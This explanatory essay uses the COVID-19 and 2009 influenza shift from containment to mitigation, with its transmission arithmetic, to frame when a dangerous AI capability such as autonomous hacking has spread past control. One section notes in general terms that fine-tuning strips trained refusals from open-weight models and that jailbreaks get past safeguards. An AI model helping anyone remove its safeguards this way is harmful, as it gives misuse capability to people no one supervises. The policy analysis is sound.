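# Deciding when a dangerous AI capability has spread too far to contain

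## What do containment and mitigation mean for a disease and for an AI capability?

When a new infectious disease appears, a health authority usually starts by trying to contain it. It tests people, isolates the infected, and traces everyone who may have caught the disease from them. This works as long as staff can link each new case to an earlier one. When they can't, the disease is spreading undetected, and the authority has to decide whether its staff should keep tracing or would do more good protecting the frail and keeping hospitals open. Governments and AI companies face a comparable decision when a dangerous ability of AI systems, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, reaches people whom nobody can supervise.

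Sacramento County, California, switched from containment to mitigation on 9 March 2020, when it had ten confirmed cases of COVID-19. In *County Announces New Mitigation Efforts COVID 19* (2020), the county said it was ending contact tracing and 14-day quarantines for people who might have caught the virus but had no symptoms, including health workers. In *To slow COVID-19 spread, California county turns to mitigation*, the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP thought similar moves would probably follow.

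Sacramento County did not know whether it had only the ten cases it had found or too many to trace. In KFF Health News' *Testing Shortages Force Extreme Shift In Strategy By Local Health Officials*, the county's health director, Peter Beilenson, put its capacity at about 20 tests a day and said that "the horse is out of the barn". KQED reported that the county also could not manage the quarantines while its health system was coping with patients. Others thought it had given up on containment too easily. Ashish Jha, a professor of global health at Harvard, wanted to keep every tool available. Alan Melnick, a health officer in Washington State, pointed out that without tests, an authority can hardly know whether it is abandoning containment too soon. Sacramento gave up containment because it lacked tests, and for the same reason it could not check whether that was the right decision.

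### The terms in public health

Containment deals with individual cases. The UK government's *Coronavirus action plan* (2020) describes it as detecting early cases, following up their close contacts, and keeping the disease from taking hold for as long as reasonably possible. It requires case numbers low enough for staff to find nearly every infection, a condition that *COVID-19 in Germany and China* includes in its definition of containment. For example, Melnick's county monitored more than 800 people during a measles outbreak in 2019.

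Suppression means reducing the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects, to below 1, so that case numbers fall. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, pointed to South Korea as a country that had managed it, at least in the short term. Like containment, suppression aims to reverse the epidemic, but it relies on measures that apply to everyone. In their model, suppression in Britain and the United States required, at a minimum, social distancing by the whole population, isolation of cases and quarantine of their households.

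Elimination goes further, to zero transmission in the community of a given territory. New Zealand chose this goal for COVID-19. Baker, Wilson and Blakely (2020), in *Elimination could be the optimal response strategy for covid-19*, proposed a definition with a time limit, for example 28 days since the last known community case went into isolation. They added a requirement that surveillance be good enough to make the zero believable, and an exemption for infected travellers in supervised quarantine. (Eradication is the same thing worldwide, as with smallpox.)

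Mitigation means accepting that the disease will keep spreading and trying to reduce the harm. In Ferguson and colleagues' terms, it lowers the reproduction number without getting it below 1. The world mostly took this course in the 2009 influenza pandemic, when early vaccine supplies went to people whose existing medical conditions put them at greater risk.

Containment and mitigation overlap more than their definitions suggest. Slowing the spread, for instance, can belong to either. According to the UK plan, which made it a separate phase called "Delay", finding and isolating early cases also helps slow the spread. A workable way to separate the two is by what the action targets. Tracing contacts targets individual cases, so it is containment even if it only buys time, while closing schools is mitigation because it slows the disease without finding cases. *Pandemic response strategies and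 threshold phenomena* goes further and rejects any fundamental distinction between suppression and mitigation. It argues that elimination is a true threshold and that everything short of it lies on a continuum where more suppression brings better results.

That is a fair objection to classifying countries by their results, but a weaker one to using the distinction to guide spending, because containment and mitigation draw on different resources. In the DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), the UK health department's current plan, early containment depends on diagnostic tests that find new cases and their contacts quickly. Once the pathogen has spread more widely, the plan shifts to treatments and to protective equipment for frontline workers. The 2020 plan was blunter about contact tracing in an established epidemic, stating that "resources would be more effectively used elsewhere".

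"Mitigation" will confuse readers from climate policy, where it means almost the opposite of its public-health sense. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), an entry in the UN's disaster-risk glossary, defines the word as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, but notes that climate policy uses it for cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that cause the problem. Climate policy calls living with the consequences "adaptation". Writers on AI risk use "risk mitigation" for any protective measure, including those a developer takes before training a model. The public-health sense is the useful one for this decision because it distinguishes stopping the spread from reducing the harm.

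### Open-weight models, closed models and fixed levels of ability

In practice, an AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets by training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Users reach a closed model through its developer's website or programming interface, so the developer can decide who uses it, watch for abuse, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the label is mostly inaccurate because the release leaves out the training data and the training pipeline. Only the weights matter for containment. Once they are released, the developer cannot see who runs the model or what for. A developer can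 still release a closed model's weights later, but cannot undo the release.

Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, or that let its provider block them. Some are built into the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others, such as filters that check inputs and outputs, run on the provider's servers, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Trained refusals are included in the download, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used data can weaken refusals by accident. They also point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a good deal of computing power and skill, so the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

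It also matters whether the thing being tracked is a fixed level of capability or the frontier, meaning the best models at a given time. Discussion of AI tends to follow the frontier, which keeps moving, while a fixed level, such as the ability to write a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) unaided, is the same in any year and for any model. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that the danger from terrorists and criminals depends on fixed levels. If a novice with AI help can black out a power grid, the grid does not become safe because someone else builds a better model. Some people reply that defenders will always have the better models. Toner grants that this can help to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of a defence that still has to be built.

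The distinction matters because training the best model in the world gets more expensive over time, while matching a level already reached gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A related measure is the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a level reached by a closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

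### Three things that "containing" an AI capability can mean

Containing an AI capability can mean limiting who can build a model that has it. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and governments can track those chips or restrict their export.

Containment can also mean limiting who obtains the weights of an existing model. The developer withholds the weights or delays publishing them, and guards them against theft.

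It can also mean limiting what a model will do for people who use it through its developer's service. Developers do this with safeguards and by closing the accounts of customers who break the rules. Toner finds the same three elements, called compute security, information security and AI safeguards, in a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for keeping dangerous AI away from malicious actors.

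These controls can fail separately. If a thief copies a model's weights, chip controls may still limit who can train its successor. If a user finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, the weights are still secure and the provider can try to fix the gap. An open-weight release is more serious because the developer gives up control of both the weights and the service at once. Only chip controls then remain. Toner thinks these are useless against a person stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of groups that can build a world-class computing cluster. Saying that a capability "is still contained" is therefore of little use without specifying which control still works.

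(AI researchers also use "containment" for keeping an AI system itself inside a sealed test environment. That is a separate problem from keeping a capability away from people who would misuse it.)

### The matching words in AI policy

People who write about AI policy seldom borrow the language of epidemics, but they make much the same distinction between containment and mitigation. Their common word for containment is "nonproliferation", from nuclear arms control. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish "capability-modifying interventions", which change what AI systems can do or who gets them, from adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They place both along a chain of events that runs from the making of a system to the final damage. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, hoping to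 steal sensitive information and sell it to a foreign state.

| Link in the chain | What can be done there | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Build models that refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks | Containment |
| Diffusion | Release in stages or only through a service; remove abusive customers | Containment |
| Use | Avoid: make staff names and contact details harder to find; threaten credible punishment | Mitigation |
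| Initial harm | Defend: train staff, flag suspicious emails, let few people reach sensitive files | Mitigation |
| Impact | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones, so that the theft is worth less | Mitigation |

The last column is not theirs, but it follows from their definition, since the three lower rows leave the spread of the capability untouched.

"Resilience" is the other common term on the mitigation side, and its meaning varies. Bernardi and colleagues use it to mean a society's capacity to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it more broadly, for measures that resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. The examples for cyberattacks are fairly ordinary: a second login check, networks divided to limit an intruder's movement, offline backups, and incident reports that let others learn. The same report concedes that there is little concrete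 evidence on how well such measures work against AI risks in particular, which should temper any confidence in mitigation as a safe fallback. Interest in resilience is still growing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, and gave the difficulty of preventing misuse of open-weight models as a reason to study it.

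### One capability at a time, and some of each

The switch is the decision to move the main effort from containment to mitigation for one named disease or capability. It makes little sense for AI as a whole, because a single model has many abilities and open-weight models catch up on them at different rates. A government could reasonably stop trying to contain today's level of exploit-writing ability while still guarding the weights of models that go well beyond that level or that could help someone make a pathogen.

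The switch from containment to mitigation does not have to be total. On the day of Sacramento's announcement, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, called the choice between the two "a false dichotomy" and asked every country to combine them (Ghebreyesus, 2020, *World Health Organization Opening Statement on COVID-19*). King County in Washington State, for example, moved away from contact tracing but kept the 14-day quarantine for people exposed to the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Framework for Implementation of COVID-19 Community Mitigation Measures for Lower-Resource Countries* allowed health authorities short of resources to limit tracing to high-risk settings once the virus was spreading in the community, while continuing to isolate confirmed cases. For AI, Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls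 on capability. Toner criticises nonproliferation but still favours modest delays to the spread of a capability because they lengthen the "adaptation buffer", the time defenders have to prepare before it becomes widely available.

But combining containment and mitigation still means funding both from one budget. Wuhan assigned some 9,000 people to contact tracing, in 1,800 teams of five. Cyrus Shahpar, who once led a rapid response team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told KFF Health News that American health departments "would never be able to do that".

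## What makes an outbreak possible to contain?

Whether an outbreak can be contained depends on staff and money, but also on how many people each infected person infects and how much of that happens before anyone can tell the person is ill. Nine thousand contact tracers, as in Wuhan, would be more than enough against some diseases but nearly useless against others. Any comparison with AI has to start from these two properties of the disease, because containment was designed around them.

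### R0 and R

Epidemiologists write the reproduction number as R, and its value at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune and nobody has taken precautions, as R0. R then changes as people gain immunity or authorities step in. Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, their review of the first COVID-19 estimates.

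An outbreak dies out if R, the average number of people each case infects, stays below 1. If R is 2, ten cases lead to 20 in the next round of infection, then 40, then 80. If R is 0.8, ten cases lead to eight, then about six, and the outbreak ends after roughly 50 cases in all. Containment can therefore work without preventing every infection. If each case would otherwise infect three people on average (an R0 of 3), containment has to prevent slightly more than two thirds of infections.

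Early in an outbreak, it can be hard to know what share of infections must be prevented to stop its growth. By March 2020, peer-reviewed estimates of R0, the average number of people each case infects when no one is immune, ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 for Hubei, the Chinese province where COVID-19 first spread. At the low end, preventing 52% of infections would have been enough, while the high end required 80%. The average also hides variation between cases. Biggerstaff and colleagues cite data from Shenzhen in which 9% of cases caused 80% of the infections. When transmission is this uneven, most infected travellers don't start an outbreak, but a few start large clusters.

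### Transmission before symptoms

In 2003, health authorities stopped SARS, a severe respiratory disease, without a vaccine or effective treatment. They isolated people with symptoms and quarantined their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked which other diseases the same two measures could control. Both measures begin when somebody notices symptoms, so they cannot prevent infections that happen earlier. Fraser and colleagues called the share of such infections θ (theta), which includes transmission by people who will fall ill later and by people who never do. They concluded that θ matters about as much to controlling an outbreak as R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

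The reason is simple arithmetic. An infected person infects R0 others on average, of whom θ × R0 catch the disease before the person has symptoms and (1 − θ) × R0 catch it afterwards. Isolation can only prevent the second group. If it does so with effectiveness ε (epsilon), where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, it removes ε(1 − θ) × R0 infections, which leaves:

R = R0[1 − ε(1 − θ)]

Containment requires this value to be below 1. With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and the condition simplifies to R0 × θ < 1, which means the average infected person must infect fewer than one other before symptoms appear. Otherwise, isolating sick people will not stop the outbreak, however thoroughly it is done.

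This simplifies Fraser and colleagues' model by covering only isolation. The full model also tracks how infectious a person is over time and includes contact tracing, and they used simulations to find where control fails. Both versions assume that people mix evenly and are isolated as soon as they have symptoms. In practice there is a delay. SARS patients in Hong Kong waited even longer at the start of the outbreak than later, when they were still taking two days or more to go to hospital. Such a delay has the same effect as a higher θ, because more infections happen before isolation.

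For SARS, Fraser and colleagues used an R0 of 2 to 4 and put θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms, below 11%. If R0 is 3 and θ is 0.1, isolation has to be about 74% effective to contain the outbreak, which is demanding but achievable in hospitals.

COVID-19, by contrast, would keep spreading even if everyone who felt ill isolated immediately. Bradshaw, Alley and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, used an R0 of 2.5 and took 48% of transmission to happen before symptoms, so perfect isolation would leave R at 2.5 × 0.48 = 1.2. The true share of transmission without symptoms (θ) is probably higher than 48%, because some infected people never have symptoms. Bradshaw and colleagues put these people at 45% of cases and assumed they were half as infectious as the rest. If the 48% applies only to people who do fall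 ill, θ comes to about 0.63 and R to about 1.6.

The table applies the formula to six cases. The inputs are single values from wide ranges, so the last two columns are rough.

| Disease | R0 | θ | R with perfect isolation | Isolation needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Influenza, 2009 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 48% |
| Smallpox | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 95% |
| Influenza, 1918 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 74% |
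| COVID-19 | 2.5 | 0.48 | 1.2 | Not possible |
| HIV | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Not possible |

Smallpox spreads far more readily than COVID-19 but is easier to contain, because the rash shows who is infectious. HIV spreads slowly, but most transmission happens long before the patient develops AIDS. Fraser and colleagues thought isolation and contact tracing would have done little to control the early HIV pandemic, at least if tracers looked only for people the patient might have infected.

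Influenza falls between SARS and COVID-19. Fraser and colleagues estimate its θ at 30 to 50%. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites an R0 of 1.2 to 1.6 for the 2009 pandemic and 1.8 or more for 1918. In theory, isolation alone could therefore stop either virus, but with a θ of 50% and an R0 of 1.8, it would need to be 89% effective against the 1918 strain.

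Fraser and colleagues were much more pessimistic, predicting that influenza would be very hard to control even with 90% quarantining and contact tracing. They attributed this to transmission before symptoms, but they had no firm R0 for a new strain and allowed for values up to 21, an upper limit taken from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school. The lower values that Merler and colleagues cite weaken the part of the case that depends on a high R0. The better reason for pessimism is speed. Influenza has an incubation period of about two days and an infectious period of three or four, so if a person who feels ill at work stays until the evening, much of the time available for tracing has already passed. Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, found that tracing hardly works against influenza even when it is instantaneous,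 and that a delay of at most half a day is enough to make it useless. Tracers have more time with smallpox and SARS.

The speed of an epidemic depends on the generation time, the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time as roughly 0.69 × generation time ÷ (R0 − 1). With an R0 of 2.5 and a generation time of five days, cases double every 2.3 days. An authority that takes a week to react would face about eight times as many cases as it would have at the start of that week.

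In principle, health authorities can learn θ from the first few hundred cases by tracing each infection back and asking whether the infector had symptoms at the time. An authority that cannot trace its early cases therefore also lacks the evidence on whether tracing could work, which makes Sacramento's position in March 2020 worse than it looked. A rising θ can mean that containment is working, because isolation prevents later infections and leaves the earlier ones as a larger share of the total. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that θ probably rose early in the pandemic because patients were getting into isolation faster.

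### Adding contact tracing

Contact tracing can make containment possible where isolating the sick fails, because it reaches people before they have symptoms. According to *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* (Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues, 2021), an outbreak comes under control without other measures only if the share of transmission before isolation is below 1/R0, whether symptoms or tracing led to the isolation. For COVID-19 with an R0 of 2.5, the limit is 40%. Isolating people only once they have symptoms is too late to meet that limit, so tracers have to find many of them earlier.

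In *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020) simulated outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 cases to test whether tracing and isolation could control them. Each infected person could infect a random number of others, usually few but occasionally many, until they isolated. Tracers found each new case with a set probability, and anyone they traced isolated as soon as symptoms appeared. Everyone else with symptoms isolated after a delay, with a median of either 3.4 days, as in Singapore late in the SARS outbreak, or 8.1 days, as in Wuhan early in the COVID-19 outbreak. The team ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. An outbreak counted as controlled if no new infections occurred between 12 and 16 weeks after the start, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases.

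In the main scenario, with 20 initial cases, an R0 of 2.5 and the short delay, tracing 80% of contacts controlled about 90% of outbreaks. But the same tracing controlled only 31% with the long delay, and 37% if one case in ten had no symptoms. Starting with 40 cases also lowered the chance of success, which supports acting while an outbreak is small.

The main scenario also assumed that only 15% of transmission happened before symptoms, a third of the share Bradshaw and colleagues used a year later. Hellewell and colleagues were cautious in other respects, since they left out distancing and assumed that tracers wouldn't quarantine contacts without symptoms. Even so, the 80% figure is better read as a minimum for a virus somewhat easier to control than the real one.

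Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read (2020), in *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, used a survey in which 5,802 people in Britain reported more than 50,000 encounters in a day. They extrapolated to two weeks and estimated that the average person had 217 contacts. Of these, 59 lasted at least 15 minutes, and the person could identify 36 of those 59, while the rest were strangers. The team then simulated which contacts an infected person would infect, assuming an R0 of 3 and a higher risk with longer contact.

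If tracers reached all 36 contacts before any of them became infectious, R fell from 3 to 0.18. In this model R falls in proportion to the share of those contacts traced, so it drops below 1 once tracers find 71% of them. Most infections pass between people who know each other or spend a long time together, so missing strangers does little harm. Tracing only longer contacts reduces the workload, but a definition that required more than four hours together left more than one untraced infection per case, so the outbreak would continue.

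The fall to 0.18 depends on assumptions that Keeling and colleagues call extremely optimistic: every infected person comes to the authorities' attention, and every contact is found in time. Bradshaw and colleagues assumed instead that health services would spot only half of the people with symptoms, that tests would miss 30% of infections, and that tracing would take time. Under those conditions, the usual practice of tracing the people a known case may have infected lowered R by at most 0.24. Also tracing who infected the known case and whom else that person infected, and covering contacts from six days before symptoms instead of two, lowered R by up to 0.9. Backward tracing helps because it leads to the few people who infect many. Still, once R0 reached 3.25, no method they tried had more than a 10% chance of controlling the outbreak.

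The predicted benefit of contact tracing depends mostly on how many cases the authority finds, and how quickly. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review of 32 papers, found that in real outbreaks, places with contact tracing consistently had better control of the disease, but it rated this evidence as very low in certainty. Its advice, which comes largely from models, is to isolate a sick person and quarantine at least 80% of their contacts within two or three days of the person falling ill.

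### When cases outrun the tracers

Contact tracing at this level also takes a great deal of work. Hellewell and colleagues put no limit on the number of people tracers could follow, but noted that many of the outbreaks they counted as controlled peaked at 25 to 100 cases a week. If each case has 20 contacts, tracers would have to find 2,000 people in a week with 100 cases, or 3,600 using Keeling and colleagues' average of 36 contacts.

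A staff that can't keep up traces a smaller share of cases, and that raises R. Scarabel and colleagues model this by letting the share fall as capacity divided by demand. A made-up example shows what follows. Suppose R is 0.8 if tracers follow up every case and 1.6 if they follow up none, and they can handle 100 cases a day. Up to that number R stays at 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Beyond it, with N cases a day, they cover a share of 100/N, and:

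R = 1.6 − 0.8 × (100/N)

R reaches 1 when tracers cover three quarters of the cases, which happens at about 133 cases a day. A region with 120 cases a day has more than its tracers can cover, but R is still 0.93. Daily cases drop to 112 in the next round of infection and 99 in the one after, and the tracers catch up. In a region with 150 cases a day, daily cases rise to 160, then 176, 202 and 243. Each rise leaves a larger share untraced, so R climbs from 1.07 to 1.27 even though neither the virus nor anyone's behaviour has changed.

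Waiting also increases the capacity needed for recovery. To bring R back to 1, the second region needs capacity for 113 cases a day at the start and 182 four rounds later. R gives little warning, because it is 0.8 at both 20 and 100 cases a day. An authority therefore has to compare cases with capacity as well as watch R.

The example is probably too optimistic, since overloaded tracers also get slower. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, argue that delays eventually exceed the generation time, which they put at four days, and that tracing then achieves nothing. Their model of Germany's system divides infected people into a "traced" group, who isolate, and a "hidden" group, who behave like everyone else. Control can fail because the hidden group infects too many people for tracing to compensate, or because new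 cases exceed the number that tracers can handle.

To test the second, they added 4,000 undetected infections, nearly all within a week, as if holidaymakers had come home with the virus. A system that could trace up to 718 new cases a day slowly returned to normal, but one with a limit of 470 lost control, even though it had looked just as stable beforehand. Repeated smaller shocks could also cause a loss of control. The larger system could handle one group of about 3,300 infections, but a second group of that size six weeks later overwhelmed it. When the groups arrived three months apart, it coped with two and was overwhelmed by the third.

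Control can also be lost without a sudden shock. In another run, Contreras and colleagues raised the hidden group's reproduction number from 1.8 to 2.0, as a slight relaxation of distancing might. Cases grew slowly for about 100 days until they reached the tracing limit, and then rose sharply. The cause of that surge was the change about 100 days earlier, not behaviour in the week before it.

They recommend keeping a safety margin below both limits. They found that tracing could cope with a hidden reproduction number of up to about 1.9 (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.7). Without precautions, R0 is 3.3, so in their model tracing works only if people also reduce their contacts. A region that has lost control can regain it with a lockdown strict enough to bring cases down to what tracers can manage. Scarabel and colleagues found, however, that if an authority briefly suspends tracing and cases exceed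 its capacity in the meantime, restarting the same programme may not be enough to regain control.

"Control" has different meanings in these studies. For Hellewell and colleagues, it means that the outbreak ends. Contreras and colleagues assume that travellers keep bringing the virus in, so the best result possible is a low and steady number of cases, which Hellewell and colleagues would have counted as failure. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, list three possible aims: eliminating the disease locally, keeping R below 1, and keeping severe cases to a number that hospitals can manage. In 2022 and 2023 the UK aimed to keep R below 1 for mpox, because elimination seemed unachievable in the time available. An authority can't sensibly say that containment has failed until it has chosen between these aims.

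Thompson and colleagues regard R0 and θ as only a useful rule of thumb. Containment also depends on whether the symptoms are distinctive and whether people comply, which they may not do if quarantine costs them their wages. The same disease may be controllable in a rich country but not in a poor one, and a virus that is controllable at first may evolve to spread faster.

### How much delay a laboratory escape allows

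Detection has to come first, and the time it takes is easiest to study when the outbreak's starting point is known. Merler and colleagues simulated a modified influenza virus escaping from a high-security laboratory in the Netherlands through one infected worker. Their model represented individual people in households, schools and workplaces, with realistic commuting. In the simulation, once somebody noticed an early case, the authorities needed some days to link it to the laboratory. They then isolated the laboratory, quarantined its workers' households, traced contacts, and closed 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. Merler and colleagues counted an outbreak as contained if the virus disappeared within five months and caused fewer than 1,000 cases.

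Containment worked more than 90% of the time when R0 was below 1.5, the response was delayed by three days, and infected close contacts had a 60% chance of being detected. Slower responses sometimes worked too, but the longest workable delay shrank quickly as R0 rose.

| R0 | Close contacts detected | Delay that still allows likely containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | More than 60% | Up to about 30 days |
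| 1.5 | More than 80% | Up to about 10 days |
| Above 1.5 | More than 60% | No more than 3 to 5 days, and success is less certain |

A virus as transmissible as the 1918 strain falls in the last row. Most outbreaks either stayed small or grew very large. A typical contained outbreak involved three infections and two traced cases, while outbreaks that escaped control at an R0 of 1.5 passed 10,000 cases within five months.

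Some escapes went unnoticed because the worker's colleagues and family showed no detectable infection but the virus had already reached a stranger. For an R0 above 1.5, the chance of this happening was as high as 5% if the authorities could detect 60% of infected close contacts, and 15% if they could detect 40%. For less transmissible viruses, most failures came from these missed escapes. When the authorities did notice in time, they contained the outbreak in nearly every run.

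Merler and colleagues left out vaccines and antiviral drugs, which might improve the odds of containment. But Rotterdam was probably the most favourable of the European cities they compared, and they assumed better surveillance around a laboratory than elsewhere. If an influenza virus emerged naturally somewhere without that surveillance, the three to five days could pass before anyone knew there was an outbreak.

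## How did influenza planners decide when to stop containing?

In 2005, influenza planners most feared H5N1, a bird flu that sometimes infected people in Southeast Asia but could not yet spread easily between them. If it gained that ability, a fast response might stop it in the district where it started. The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote a plan for doing this, and many governments planned what to do if it failed. These plans covered starting containment in much more detail than ending it. When a different virus caused a pandemic in 2009, health authorities had to work out largely for themselves how to end containment.

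### The simulations of 2005

The idea of stopping a pandemic at its source came from computer models. *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia* (Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues, 2005) simulated the 85 million people living in Thailand and a 100-kilometre strip around it, grouped into households, schools and workplaces. Each run began with one infected person in the countryside. With an R0 of 1.5, the outbreak mostly stayed near its starting point for 30 days and became nationwide between days 60 and 90, so containment had to work before then.

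The main tool was oseltamivir, an antiviral drug that healthy people can take as protection. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that it cut a person's chance of infection by 30% and made people who still caught the virus 60% less infectious. If everyone took it, R would fall to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of its original value, which is enough to stop a virus with an R0 of up to about 3.6. But that would take at least two courses of the drug for every person in the country. They therefore looked for ways to treat only people near known cases, starting once 20 cases had been detected and reaching people within two days of each new case. The table gives the highest R0 at which each approach was likely to work.

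| Approach | Highest R0 |
|---|---|
| Drugs for the household, school and workplace of each case | 1.25 |
| Drugs for everyone within 5 km of each case | 1.5 |
| Drugs for people living near each case, with schools and workplaces closed | 1.7 |
| Drugs for people living near each case, with travel in and out restricted | 1.8 |
| Drugs, closures and travel restrictions together | 1.9 |

Ferguson and colleagues thought a stockpile of 3 million antiviral courses should be enough to contain an outbreak. A virus like that of 1918, with an R0 of about 1.8, would have been at the limit of what planners could contain. Containment also depended on good surveillance, and was less likely to succeed if health workers found fewer than 80% of the people with recognisable symptoms, who made up only half of all infections.

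In a second simulation, of 500,000 people in rural Southeast Asia, drugs alone could contain outbreaks up to an R0 of about 1.6. Giving them to the close contacts of most cases contained 98% of outbreaks at an R0 of 1.4, but only 33% at 1.7. Results were about the same whether the response began one week or three weeks after the first case. Drugs alone worked less well if the response began after four weeks, when there were 85 cases on average, and household quarantine worked less well if it began after six weeks, when there were 313.

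Even a failed containment attempt could be useful, because in Ferguson and colleagues' model it delayed widespread infection by a month or more. An early WHO draft, described in CIDRAP's *WHO issues rapid-response plan for flu pandemic*, estimated that each day gained would allow the production of about 5 million doses of vaccine, or about 150 million in a month. These benefits were theoretical, since WHO acknowledged that nobody had ever tried to stop a pandemic near its start, according to CIDRAP's *WHO issues revised plan to douse pandemic spark*.

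### WHO's protocol of 2007

WHO's (2007) rapid containment protocol set fairly clear conditions for starting. The influenza virus had to be new and spreading efficiently between people, as shown, for example, by five or more closely related cases or two or more generations of transmission. It also had to be still confined to a limited area where containment was practical. The affected country's government would decide whether to start after assessing the evidence jointly with WHO.

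WHO did not require illness to be severe before attempting containment. It reasoned that the first cases of a pandemic might be mild and later ones severe, so waiting for serious illness could mean missing the only chance to stop it.

The authorities would then draw a Containment Zone around the known cases, as large as they could manage. Everyone in it who wasn't ill would take oseltamivir for 20 days. Schools would close, people with symptoms would isolate, and officials would discourage non-essential travel in or out. Contact tracing inside the zone would stop, since everybody there would be getting the drug. In a surrounding Buffer Zone, staff would test every suspected case and trace contacts, but would otherwise not restrict daily life. WHO held 3 million treatment courses of ten tablets for this purpose, enough for about 1.5 million people, since 20 days of protection takes two courses.

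A successful operation would last at least four to five weeks, with 20 days of drugs followed by one or two more weeks of the other measures. The protocol set no threshold for failure. If the virus appeared beyond both zones, WHO and the government would reassess and decide whether to continue. A case in the Buffer Zone could mean either that containment was failing or that the Containment Zone was too small and needed extending. The protocol also allowed a government not to start if the virus had "already spread too far", but left the government to judge how far that was.

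### The switches of 2009

Laboratories confirmed the new virus, H1N1, in Mexico and the United States on 23 April 2009, and in Scotland four days later. Its R0 was low enough for the approaches in the 2005 simulations to have worked, but those simulations started with one infected person and assumed a response within weeks. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the British response, reports that H1N1 had spread widely from its origin before anyone identified it, so WHO's kind of containment was never possible.

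Many governments nevertheless began by tracing contacts and isolating cases to slow the virus. They stopped at very different times. The European dates below come from *Pandemic Public Health Paradox* (Reintjes, Das and colleagues, 2016).

| Place | First confirmed case | Move to mitigation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 9 October | 16 November | 38 |
| Hong Kong | 1 May | About 11 June | 41 |
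| Czech Republic | 25 May | 9 July | 45 |
| United Kingdom | 27 April | 2 July | 66 |
| Denmark | 1 May | 7 July | 67 |
| Xiamen, China | 14 June | 1 September | 79 |
| Spain | 27 April | 27 July | 91 |
| Germany | 29 April | Early August | At least 94 |

Official dates can mislead. Spain had stopped tracing contacts in late June, a month before it announced the change.

Hong Kong switched from containment to mitigation on the least evidence. It confirmed its first locally acquired infection on 10 June and closed all kindergartens and primary schools for two weeks from the next day (Wong, Goldsman and Tsui, 2016, *Economic Evaluation of Individual School Closure Strategies*). One local infection is a very sensitive trigger, but it is reasonable if mitigation means closing schools, because closures help most when few children have caught the virus.

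Rwanda stopped trying to contain the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic when cases with no link to a known one began to appear across the country. *2009 Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) Virus Outbreak and Response* (Wane, Nyatanyi and colleagues, 2012) describes how the authorities had earlier traced the first patient's contacts through her household, office, flight and hospital, and through her children's schools. After that, the national laboratory could not test everyone, so it tested people who were severely ill or at high risk, and took no more than ten samples from a new cluster. Doctors reserved oseltamivir for the same groups, and 30 district hospitals took over managing the outbreak. Rwanda had 494 confirmed cases, none of them fatal.

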